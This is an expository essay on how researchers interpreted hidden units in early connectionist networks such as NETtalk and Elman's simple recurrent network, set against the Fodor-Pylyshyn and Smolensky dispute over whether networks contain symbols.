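# Reading the hidden units of 1980s and 1990s neural networks, and the dispute over whether they contain symbols

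## Background: hidden units and the dispute over symbols

A hidden unit lies between the input and output of an artificial neural network, and its role is set by training rather than by a designer. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers trained small networks, some with only ten hidden units, to pronounce written words, predict the next word of a sentence or judge simple logical arguments. They then examined the hidden units to find out what training had produced. They often found groups of activity patterns that matched vowels and consonants, or nouns and verbs, and narrow ranges of activity that matched rules of logic.

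Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagreed about what the order in the hidden units meant. Connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, competed with the classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in a computer program. Some concluded that the networks contained classical symbols. Others thought the networks showed how a mind could do without them, and still others held that a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

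### A network with one hidden unit

Each unit in a network has a numerical activity, and each connection between units has a weight. A unit's input is the sum of the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. An activation function turns that sum into the unit's own activity. In the simplest case, the function is a threshold. The unit is on (1) if the sum exceeds some value and off (0) otherwise.

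The standard example of why networks need hidden units is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two inputs connected directly to an output cannot compute this. Each input alone must push the sum past the threshold, and the threshold cannot be below zero, because the output must stay off when both inputs are off. The two inputs together therefore also push the sum past the threshold, turning the output on when it should be off.

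Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams give a hand-built solution in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the collection that gave connectionism most of its methods. Every connection from an input has weight 1, and the connection from the hidden unit to the output unit has weight −2. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

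| Inputs | Sum into hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum into output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

Here the hidden unit plainly stands for "both inputs are on", because its designers gave it that job.

Back-propagation, the learning procedure of the same chapter, does away with the designer. It works with slopes, so it needs units whose activity changes smoothly. The usual choice is the logistic activation function,

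o = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)),

where s is the weighted sum, b is the unit's bias (a number that does the work of a threshold) and o is the resulting activity, somewhere between 0 and 1. The slope of this curve at any point is o(1 − o).

Training repeats one cycle many times. Activity passes forward from an input pattern to the output, and the program compares each output o with its target t to compute the output unit's error signal, δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o). A hidden unit has no target, so the program computes its error signal from those of the units it feeds. The program multiplies each of those signals by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o). It then changes every weight by η · δ · o, where δ is the receiving unit's error signal, o is the sending unit's output, and η is a small constant called the learning rate.

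Suppose an output is too low and has an error signal of 0.1, and a hidden unit with activity 0.5 feeds it through a weight of −2. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.25 × (0.1 × −2) = −0.05. Its weights from active inputs decrease slightly, so it becomes less active and suppresses the output less. With small enough steps, the procedure reduces the squared error. It can get stuck at a point where every small step increases the error, though this happened only twice in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or.

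No one specifies what a hidden unit should stand for in this procedure. The trainer supplies inputs and targets, the weights start at small random values, and any set of weights that brings the error down will do. Rumelhart and McClelland's book reports that a network with one hidden unit learned exclusive-or after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on, roughly the mirror image of the hand-built version. Something similar happened with a harder task, in which the output had to be on when an odd number of the four inputs were on. The number of active hidden units in the trained network equalled the number of zeros among the inputs, although one would expect it to equal the number of ones.

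A trained network can perform a task well using a method its makers did not foresee, and they have to look inside the network to find out what that method is.

### Local and distributed representation

A neural network with one hidden unit is easy to interpret, but one with several is harder because of how networks divide the computation among their units.

A local representation uses one unit for each thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Rumelhart and McClelland's book gives a small example of a distributed representation, in which a network had to copy eight input patterns to its output through only three hidden units. A designer would probably have given each input a three-digit binary code. Training produced eight distinct activation patterns (each a list of the hidden units' activities for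 one input), but four of them contained a unit at half strength. The second hidden unit was fully on for four of the eight inputs, so its activity alone identifies none of them. To interpret the hidden units, one has to treat the three activities together as a point in three-dimensional space and see which points lie near each other.

Connectionists wanted distributed representation partly because it generalises automatically and resists damage. If similar activation patterns represent chimpanzees and gorillas, changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also changes what the network predicts about gorillas. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski demonstrated the resistance to damage in another chapter of the book. They used a different learning procedure to train a network that linked 20 strings of letters to 20 sets of meaning features through 20 intermediate units, then removed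 each intermediate unit in turn and tested all the strings. The network still gave exactly the right features in 98.6% of 10,000 tests. If each unit had served only one string, each removal would have wiped out one of the 20 strings, and the figure would have been about 95%.

The same property makes a network hard to read. No unit in such a network stands for one particular thing, so a researcher who records one unit at a time may see its activity rise and fall without being able to say why.

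### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn set the terms of the debate with their attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They pointed out that both sides assign meanings to inner states but disagree about how those states relate to one another. In a network, as they describe it, the only basic relation is causal, in that activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another. A classical architecture also has a structural relation, in which one representation can be part of another.

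Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical architecture by two claims. The first is that its complex representations are made of parts, called constituents, which are themselves representations and are present whenever the whole is present. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. The second claim is that the architecture's operations respond to that structure.

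They compare two machines that infer A from "A&B". The classical machine has a tape and one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", and the rule works on any conjunction, however long its parts. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with an excitatory connection to a node labelled "A". It makes the same inference, but the first node does not contain the second. Only the label has parts, and renaming the nodes would not change how the machine runs. This point about labels later mattered a good deal in the study of hidden units, because the researcher always supplies their labels afterwards.

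Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think distributed representation would help, because a node can be spread over a thousand units and still have no meaningful parts. Nor does it help if the units do carry meanings. The pattern for CUP might include a unit for "has a handle", which represents something true of cups, but that unit is not a part of CUP in the way that the word "Mary" is a part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

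They also considered units that combine a thing with its role, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". Such units work for one thought at a time. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six are active if the person believes that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific units would separate the two beliefs, but the number needed soon approaches the number of sentences in a language.

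This difference in design matters because there is evidence that thoughts have constituents. The evidence Fodor and Pylyshyn rely on most is systematicity: a mind able to think one thought can also think its structural variants. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had learned English from a phrase book, one whole sentence at a time, might not. The classical explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who can form one has everything needed to form the other. In a network, the two thoughts have separate nodes, so a network may have one without the other.

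A connectionist could reply that networks can be built or trained to be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this but say it misses the point, which is to explain why minds are always systematic. An architecture that permits both systematic and unsystematic minds does not explain why we find only systematic ones. To refute their argument, a connectionist has to show that something about networks, or about how they learn, makes systematicity the expected result, and a single systematic network does not show that.

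Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has two weak points. First, they extend systematicity to animals without language, reasoning that a creature able to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could surely learn to pick the reverse. They say they are "prepared to bet" on this but offer no experiments. Second, their examples of network inference are diagrams with one labelled node per thought. They say that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. That is true if the patterns have no internal structure, but a diagram cannot show whether the patterns that training produces have any.

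At the end they list four courses open to connectionists:

- keep representations without structure, and leave systematicity unexplained;
- accept structured representations but let mere association operate on them, which in their view leaves the coherence of reasoning unexplained;
- treat networks as a theory of implementation, that is, of how the brain realises classical symbols and rules;
- give up on networks as a general account of thought and keep them for tasks such as statistical inference.

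Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument presented a dilemma for anyone who wanted a general theory of the mind. A network without constituents and operations that respond to them fails to explain systematicity, while a network with both implements a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to implementation, but they denied that it added anything new to psychology, any more than the biochemistry of neurons does.

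### Smolensky's subsymbols

Some connectionists had already accepted part of this. The chapter on distributed representation in Rumelhart and McClelland's book recommends treating such representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, but adds that they have useful properties of their own. Smolensky (1988) sought a larger role for connectionism in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. His article answers the charge of mere implementation, though it is not a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who quote from it.

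Smolensky defines a subsymbol, the activity of a single unit in a network, both semantically and syntactically. Semantically, where a classical theory has one symbol, a network has many subsymbols, each standing for something finer than the concepts people consciously use. For example, a well-known model of English past tenses represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Syntactically, by which he means computationally, subsymbols take part in numerical computation rather than symbol manipulation. A network uses many small numerical operations to do what a classical model does in one discrete step, such as fetching an item from memory.

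Smolensky accepts that a network can be described in terms of symbols, but he denies that such a description can be complete, formal and precise for intuitive and skilled thinking, as opposed to the deliberate following of rules. In his view, the exact laws hold at the level of units, and the symbolic account approximates them, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. A program implemented on a computer, by contrast, describes exactly what the computer does at the program's level, so one can predict the result without mentioning voltages. Smolensky wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he had in mind if valid networks turned out to implement symbolic programs in this exact sense.

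Fodor and Pylyshyn were unimpressed by the semantic half. They noted that classical theorists had analysed concepts and speech sounds into finer features for decades, and that doing so does not settle questions about constituents. They objected more strongly to the claim about context. Smolensky had suggested that the pattern for "coffee" differs depending on whether one extracts it from "can with coffee" or "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between the versions. But the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. If its meaning shifts with context, connectionists must explain how similar the meanings have to be for the conclusion to follow, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of none who had.

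### Why the quarrel made people open networks

Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knew in 1988. Smolensky's position implies that a symbolic description of a trained network will fit only roughly, while the implementation view implies that it should fit exactly. Smolensky listed the analysis of learned hidden units as one way to find out how networks represent things, but said that work on this and related methods had so far had "at best modest success".

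In a 1989 paper, Michael Mozer and Smolensky remarked that networks resemble brains in that anyone who opens one up sees only "a big pile of goo". Berkeley, a philosopher who had helped to analyse a network trained on logic problems, quotes the remark in a later paper, *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. Berkeley also reports a more damaging charge that the psychologist Michael McCloskey made in 1991. McCloskey argued that if nobody can interpret or analyse trained networks in detail, they "should not be viewed as theories of human cognitive functions", or even as demonstrations of particular theoretical points.

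The charge has force whatever one thinks about symbols. A network that makes the same errors as a child has matched the child's behaviour, but if its makers cannot say how it does so, they now have to explain the network as well as the child. Connectionists therefore had to interpret their networks to have a theory at all. Berkeley also saw interpretation as a way to give the word "subsymbol" some definite content, by training a network on an indisputably symbolic task and finding out what its units do.

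Researchers interpreted hidden units with several tools, including hierarchical cluster analysis, which shows the similarities among activation patterns as a tree, and networks of "value units", whose activities tend to fall into separate bands. Whichever tool is used, three questions about a trained network need separate answers.

A researcher can check for order in the hidden units by recording their activation patterns and looking for groups or directions that match some description of the inputs.

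Finding that order does not show that the network uses it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about labels applies here, since a researcher can write "vowels" beside a cluster without affecting the network. The cluster might merely reflect similarities already present in the input. Better evidence comes from interventions such as ablation, in which researchers remove or silence a unit to see how the output changes.

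Whether a network uses its hidden-unit activity symbolically depends on the standard applied. The classical standard requires the activity to have constituents and the network to perform operations that respond to them. On a looser standard, it may be enough that the activity stands for something.

For the hidden unit in the network that learned exclusive-or, the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. Its activity is orderly, since it comes on only when both inputs are off. The network uses it, because without it the output would wrongly come on when both inputs are off. But unlike the description "neither input is on", the unit has no constituents, since it has no separate parts that stand for "the first input is off" and "the second input is off".

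## NETtalk: clusters of speech sounds

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English from its spelling, was connectionists' first widely known example of order in hidden units. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it to convert letters into phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. This is hard in English because the same letter can have different sounds. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but short in "have", and a "c" sounds like an "s" in "center" but like a "k" in most other places. Commercial programs of the time used hand-written rules for regular cases and looked up the exceptions in a dictionary. NETtalk had neither, and it used the same weights for regular and irregular words, so nobody could tell from its design whether it had formed anything like a rule, or even a category like "vowel".

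### The network and its task

Text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to produce the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units (26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries), and exactly one of them is on. The 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The network has 18,629 weights, including a threshold for every unit.

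NETtalk uses a local code for letters and a distributed code for phonemes. Twenty-one of the output units stand for articulatory features, most of which describe how a speaker makes a sound, such as the place in the mouth, the height of the tongue, and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The "b" in "bet", for example, is voiced, labial (made with the lips) and a stop (a brief closure of the airflow), so those three units should turn on. The output rarely matches any phoneme's code exactly, so the program picks the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with it.

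Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained several versions by back-propagation on the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary. The version with 80 hidden units, which they later analysed, gave the right phoneme 95% of the time. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98%, and got 77% of the phonemes right across the whole dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which were not in its training set. Even a network with no hidden units got 82% right on the training words, so much of English pronunciation can be predicted from a weighted sum over the letters in the window.

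They also argued that the network was too small to memorise the dictionary. It kept working when they changed every weight at random by up to 0.5, which suggested that four bits per weight would be enough. On that estimate the network holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes nearly two million. The argument is weaker for the 1,000 training words, which by the same estimate need only about 100,000 bits. The network's performance on unfamiliar words is better evidence that it had learned regularities.

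In a version of NETtalk trained on a child's recorded speech, the output soon distinguished vowels from consonants. But it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it sounded like babbling.

### What single hidden units did

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first examined each hidden unit's activity for each letter of each word. About 20% of the units, or 16 of the 80, were highly active for any given input, and most of the rest were nearly inactive. The code was therefore between a local representation and one in which every unit helps represent every input.

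A few units had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels. Most took part in several regularities at once, and when Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared networks that had started from different random weights, they could not find units in one that had the same role as units in another. A list of what each unit meant would therefore have described only one training run. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead studied whole activation patterns, which they sorted with a standard statistical method.

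### How hierarchical cluster analysis works

Hierarchical cluster analysis builds its tree by repeatedly merging the most similar patterns. Suppose that a network has two hidden units and that four inputs produce these invented patterns:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Each pattern is a point on a plane, and the usual measure of dissimilarity is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points. P and R differ by 0.8 on the first unit and 0.6 on the second, so the distance between them is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.00. The other distances are 0.20 for P and Q, 0.30 for R and S, 0.81 for Q and S, 0.85 for P and S, and 0.89 for Q and R.

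1. The closest pair is P and Q, so the program merges them at height 0.20.
2. The program now needs a distance between the group PQ and each remaining point. Under the rule called complete linkage, it takes the distance to the farthest member, which gives 1.00 for R and 0.85 for S. R and S are still only 0.30 apart, so they merge next.
3. Two groups remain. Their farthest members are P and R, so the groups join at height 1.00.

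The tree joins P and Q at 0.20, R and S at 0.30, and the two pairs at 1.00. The long gap between 0.30 and 1.00 indicates that there really are two groups. Other linkage rules change the heights. Single linkage, which uses the distance between the nearest members, would join the pairs at 0.81, and a rule that averages all the distances between members would join them at 0.89.

The procedure produces a tree even when the data contain no groups. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 also end up in two pairs, but the pairing is arbitrary, and the forks are at heights 1.00, 1.00 and 1.41. A reader who ignores the heights cannot tell this tree from the one above.

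### Vowels and consonants

Sejnowski and Rosenberg clustered the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in NETtalk's training words, such as the letter "c" pronounced as "k". For each one, they averaged every hidden unit's activity over all occurrences of that correspondence, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then built the tree with Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

The top fork separated vowels from consonants completely. Below it, vowels grouped by letter, so different pronunciations of the same letter lay together. Consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on how similar they sounded.

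Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. They concluded that researchers should look at groups of units to find what is constant in a network, and suggested that the same might be true of neurons and synapses in the brain. Philosophers soon used the tree to argue about whether networks have concepts.

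The three trees agree, so the order was not an accident of a single run. Their agreement does not show where the order came from, because all three networks had the same inputs and targets.

### Rosenberg's map of the vowels

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, changed the targets. His network also had 80 hidden units, but its output layer had 55 units, one for each phoneme or special symbol. In the earlier code, "t" and "d" share most of their active units because a speaker makes them in nearly the same way. In Rosenberg's code, every pair of targets differs in exactly two units, so the targets contain no information about which sounds are alike. Any articulatory order found in the hidden units therefore could not have come from the output code.

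The paper gives the training set as 11,000 words in one sentence and 16,000 a few lines later. The larger number fits its other figures, since ten passes came to 160,000 words. After training, the network got 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 new words, which Rosenberg then used for his analysis. He averaged the hidden activity for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out the network's errors, and measured similarity by the correlation between the averages.

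Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions on the consonant side. Within the branches, however, the order was nearly the reverse of that in the first network.

| | Sejnowski and Rosenberg | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Output code | mainly articulatory features | one unit per phoneme |
| Items in the tree | 79 letter-to-sound pairs | 48 phonemes |
| Order among vowels | mainly by letter | by place and height of the tongue |
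| Order among consonants | mixed, more by sound | by typical letter |

In Rosenberg's analysis, the vowels split first into those made at the front of the mouth, as in "beat", and those made further back, as in "boot", and then by the height of the tongue. The consonants grouped by the letter that usually spells them. One group contained the sounds English spells with a "t", including both sounds of "th". Another put "f" next to "p", presumably because the "f" sound can be spelled "ph".

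The change of code could explain the consonants. With articulatory targets, similar consonants have similar target outputs, and without them, spelling is the main thing similar consonants share. But the change of code cannot explain why the vowels clustered more by articulation after the articulatory targets were removed. The choice of items may explain that. Several items in the first tree shared the letter "a" and therefore the same central input unit, whereas an average for a phoneme mixes all the letters that spell it. The two analyses also used different measures of distance, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any single change.

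To examine the vowels more closely, Rosenberg used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that account for the correlations among many variables. It first uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data vary most, then rotates those directions to make them easier to interpret. He applied it to ten vowels and left out diphthongs, such as the one in "bite", because the tongue moves while a speaker makes them.

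Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. Low vowels such as those in "father" and "bat" had high scores on one of them. The vowels of "boot" and "book" scored about 0.9 on another, which Rosenberg read as "backness", and the vowels of "beat" and "bit" scored highest on the last, which he read as "frontness". The weak central vowel in "women" also scored high on frontness, so the interpretation was not perfect. Rosenberg then used linear regression to predict the textbook values for each vowel's place and height from its three scores. The correlation between predicted and textbook values was 0.96 for both.

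These correlations are somewhat inflated because there are only ten vowels. Fitting three sets of random numbers to ten values would typically give a correlation of nearly 0.6. A correlation of 0.96 is still far above chance, and Rosenberg's tests confirmed that both fits were statistically significant. The network's hidden units contained something close to a phonetician's vowel chart, although the network had never received any information about the tongue.

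Rosenberg also checked whether this order showed in the network's behaviour. If it did, the network should confuse vowels with similar hidden patterns more often than vowels with dissimilar ones. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found that NETtalk confused similar sounds, such as the "th" of "thesis" and the "th" of "these", but the codes for those two differ only in voicing, so a small error at the output would confuse them whatever the hidden units did. Rosenberg's code rules out that explanation. His network tended to mistake vowels for other vowels and consonants for other consonants, and a map of the vowels based on these confusions resembled the map based on hidden units. The fits were weaker, at 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height, and narrowly missed significance, partly because the network made few errors to analyse.

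### Where the order came from

Rosenberg then asked why vowels should arrange themselves by tongue position in a network that knew only letters. He left the network aside and went to the dictionary, where he counted how often each letter spells each of the ten vowels. These are the percentages for five of them:

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beat" | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
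| "bit" | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| "boot" | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| "book" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| "bat" | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two high front vowels share the letters "e", "i" and "y", and the two high back vowels share "o" and "u". Rosenberg ran the same factor analysis and regression on the spelling counts. The counts predicted place with a correlation of 0.95, about as well as the hidden units had. They predicted height less well, with a correlation of 0.79 that was not statistically significant.

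Much of the vowel chart was therefore already in English spelling. Rosenberg rightly reported this as a discovery about the language, one that helps people who spell by "sounding it out", but it also limits what the chart shows about the network. Two vowels that share letters share active input units, so their averaged hidden patterns would tend to resemble each other even before training. Clustering an untrained network would have shown how much of the tree came from shared letters rather than training, but neither paper reports doing this.

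The hidden units may have added something on vowel height. Rosenberg suggested that height depends on several letters at once. If so, a table of single letters would miss it, but a network with a seven-letter window could pick it up. He predicted that a network that saw only one letter at a time would have particular trouble with vowel height. The evidence so far was a difference between 0.96 and 0.79 on ten vowels, which is suggestive but weak.

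The split between vowels and consonants, NETtalk's most famous result, is open to the same doubt. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, wrote that the tree caused excitement because nobody had given the network such distinctions in advance. Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, argued that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had given it the distinction between vowels and consonants. He counted how often each articulatory feature in their output code occurs in vowels and in consonants. "Tensed" occurs in nine vowels and no consonants, "voiced" in 21 consonants and one vowel, and only eight of the 24 features he listed occur in both. In his view, the designers had put the distinction into the targets and then found it again in the hidden units. In *Connectionist explanation*, he argued that the three trees matched because every run used the same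 targets, which forced every network into the same grouping.

Verschure's count exaggerates the separation. For example, he treats "labial" and "front" as different features, but they share an output unit in the appendix to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's paper, as do the paired terms for the other places in the mouth. His conclusion still holds, because every vowel's code includes a unit for tongue height and no consonant's does, except for a compound symbol for the start of "one", which combines a consonant with a vowel.

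He was less fair on another point. He quotes Sejnowski and Rosenberg as saying that the network starts "without considerable 'innate' knowledge" in the form of input and output codes. Their sentence continues, "but with no knowledge specific for English", which makes sense only if "without" is a slip for "with". They probably meant to concede that the codes gave the network considerable innate knowledge, though he accuses them of denying it.

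Rosenberg's network shows that the articulatory code was not necessary, because the vowel and consonant branches appeared without it. But the network still had help from the spelling. In his counts, the letters "a", "e", "i", "o", "u" and "y" account for at least 99.9% of the spellings of each of the ten vowels, so the letter in the middle of the window almost always indicates whether the sound is a vowel. The articulatory code added the same split to the targets, but the split was already in the letters. Nobody had labelled anything "vowel", but a network that kept different letters apart and treated similar cases alike was very likely to produce the grouping.

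Networks trained on recorded sound provide better evidence of a category that was not already given in the data. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser recorded one speaker saying the syllables "ba", "bi", "bu", "da", "di", "du", "ga", "gi" and "gu" about 56 times each. They split each syllable into a consonant part and a vowel part, which made 18 types of sound, and trained a network with six hidden units to give each type its own label. The labels were random nine-digit codes, so they did not reflect how the sounds are articulated.

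One hidden unit came on for all nine consonant types and stayed off for all nine vowel types. This is an easy distinction, because the opening burst of a stop consonant and the steady part of a vowel are acoustically very different. Another unit came on only for the "d" sounds, whichever of the three vowels followed. Listeners hear these sounds as the same "d", but the acoustic pattern varies a good deal with the next vowel, which makes them hard to match. Nothing in the task required the network to treat them as related.

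Elman and Zipser's units were also much easier to read than NETtalk's, probably because their networks were small. They noticed that in networks trained to reproduce their input, each hidden unit followed a type of sound more closely when there were fewer hidden units. But even in these small networks, the units' roles changed with each new set of starting weights. Certain kinds of unit kept reappearing, but Elman and Zipser never found one that stood for the vowel "u" alone, as they sometimes did for "a" and "i". Several units in the networks that reproduced their input followed no feature that Elman and Zipser could describe.

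### What averaging hides

Both NETtalk trees group letter-to-sound correspondences by their average hidden-unit patterns, which can hide how the network handles individual words. Suppose one correspondence produces the pattern (0, 1) over two hidden units in half of its contexts and (1, 0) in the other half, while another produces (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so the clustering program would merge them at height zero, even though they never produce the same pattern and neither produces the average.

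Averaging matters for the argument about symbols because it gives each letter-to-sound correspondence a single pattern by construction, so a tree of averages cannot show whether the network itself has a single pattern for each. Smolensky expected the pattern for a thing to change with its context, while Fodor and Pylyshyn held that reasoning requires something that stays the same. Rosenberg mentions that he and Sejnowski had also clustered the patterns for the letter "c" context by context and found regularities even among irregular cases.

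In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) applied both kinds of analysis to a later model of the same type. The model had 300 hidden units and two output groups, each with one unit per phoneme. It learned to pronounce all 2,998 of its one-syllable training words, including exceptions. A tree of 65 averaged correspondences separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, much as one would hope.

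The tree of individual words was less orderly. Words with a long "i" and words with a short "i" mostly formed separate clusters, but "give" was among the long ones, next to "gibe", and "pint" was among the short ones, next to "tint". The words ending in "-ind", such as "find" and "kind", were all among the short ones too. The network pronounced all these words correctly, but anyone who read the tree as a description of how it works would conclude that it had learned the rule and missed the exceptions.

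Bullinaria's longer treatment of the same model, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, gives further reasons for caution. For words with an "o", the averages for the different pronunciations lay closer to each other than to the words they were supposed to represent. The distances between points were also all similar, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the tree of averages, so the points were arranged more like the four corners of the square than like P, Q, R and S. A space of 300 dimensions has plenty of room for points to spread out evenly.

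Cluster analysis compares patterns of hidden activity by Euclidean distance, which counts every hidden unit equally, but the network does not use this distance. Each output unit responds to a weighted sum of hidden activities, so a small difference on a heavily weighted unit can change the pronunciation while a large difference elsewhere changes nothing.

Discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which known groups are furthest apart relative to their spread, does not solve the problem either. When Bullinaria applied it to 160 words, it separated long "i" from short "i" perfectly, but it did equally well when he assigned the words to two groups at random. When there are more hidden units than words, some direction will separate almost any two groups, including groups unrelated to what the network computes.

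His own solution was to use the directions the network itself uses, which are the weights into each output unit. Contribution analysis, another method of the period, also takes these weights into account. He plotted each word by the weighted sums it sends to the output units for long "i" and short "i". Now every word fell on the correct side of the border, including "give" and "pint". Irregular words such as "pint", and regular words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive", tended to lie near it.

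This picture also explained the errors the network made when he damaged it. As he shrank all the weights by the same factor, the words drifted across the plot roughly in parallel, and those nearest the border crossed it first. The first errors were therefore mostly on uncommon irregular words, which the network began to pronounce as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

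## Networks that predict the next word: clusters as word classes and as machine states

The vowel and consonant clusters in NETtalk came partly from English spelling and partly from the codes its designers chose for the sounds. A network that predicts the next word in a text gives a cleaner test, because its designer can assign every word an arbitrary code and the text supplies the targets. Any word classes in the hidden units must therefore come from word order.

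### The simple recurrent network

A network can predict the next word well only if it keeps track of earlier ones. NETtalk had a window of seven letters, but a window has a fixed length, and a pattern that moves along by one position activates a different set of input units. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory of its own activity instead. His simple recurrent network has a second group of input units, called context units, one for each hidden unit. It works through a text by repeating four steps:

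1. The program turns on the input unit for the current word. The context units hold the hidden activities from the previous word, or 0.5 each at the very start.
2. The input and context units together determine the new hidden activities, which determine the output.
3. The program compares the output with the next word in the text and changes the weights by back-propagation.
4. The program copies each hidden unit's activity to its context unit and moves on to the next word.

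The hidden pattern after the third word depends on that word and on the pattern after the second word, which depends on the first word. Information can therefore last for many steps, but the error signal goes back only one step, so training mainly preserves information that helps with the next prediction.

Elman first tried the network on a version of exclusive-or spread out in time. The input was a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it. After 600 passes, the error dropped at every third bit, where prediction is possible. One of the two hidden units was highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. The ordinary exclusive-or network described earlier, which received both inputs at once, had instead learned a unit for "both inputs are off".

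### Word classes from word order

For Elman's main experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. It filled in templates (16 in his table, 15 in his text) such as "human, verb of eating, food" and "aggressive animal, verb of destroying, breakable thing". The sentences ran together without breaks, so part of the input read "woman smash plate cat move man break car boy move girl eat bread". Each word had its own input and output units, so no word's code resembled any other's. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the 27,534 words six times.

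No network could predict this text exactly, because "woman smash" can continue with "plate" or "glass". The best a network can do is activate each possible next word in proportion to how often that word follows. Elman counted these frequencies in the text and compared them with the network's outputs. The cosine of the angle between the two lists averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

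He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and averaged the hidden patterns for each word. He applied hierarchical cluster analysis, the method Sejnowski and Rosenberg had used on NETtalk, to the 29 averages. The top fork of the resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, humans were separate from animals, and large animals from small ones. Breakable things and food formed their own groups among the inanimate nouns.

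Nothing in the codes could have produced this tree, so it is better evidence of learning than NETtalk's. The tree comes from the text, in which words of the same class appear in the same positions. *The Simple Recurrent Network*, a chapter in a handbook on such models, explains that words in the same class have similar consequences for what comes next, so a network that has to predict the next word gives them similar patterns. This is true even of classes that seem to be based on meaning. "Plate" and "glass" are grouped together because they follow "smash", and the network had no other information about plates. Elman quotes James McClelland, who compared the network's task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

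Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging each word's hidden patterns over all contexts could create word classes by itself. A word's hidden pattern depends on the words before it, and nouns of one class follow the same verbs, so their averages will be similar, possibly even without learning. Elman responded by clustering all of the more than 27,000 individual patterns. The upper branches stayed the same, and no occurrence of any word ended up in another word's branch.

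That removes part of the worry. But every occurrence of "boy" turns on the same input unit, so these patterns would have something in common even in an untrained network. The upper branches, which join different words, stayed the same, and this result is more informative. As with NETtalk, though, there is no comparison with an untrained network.

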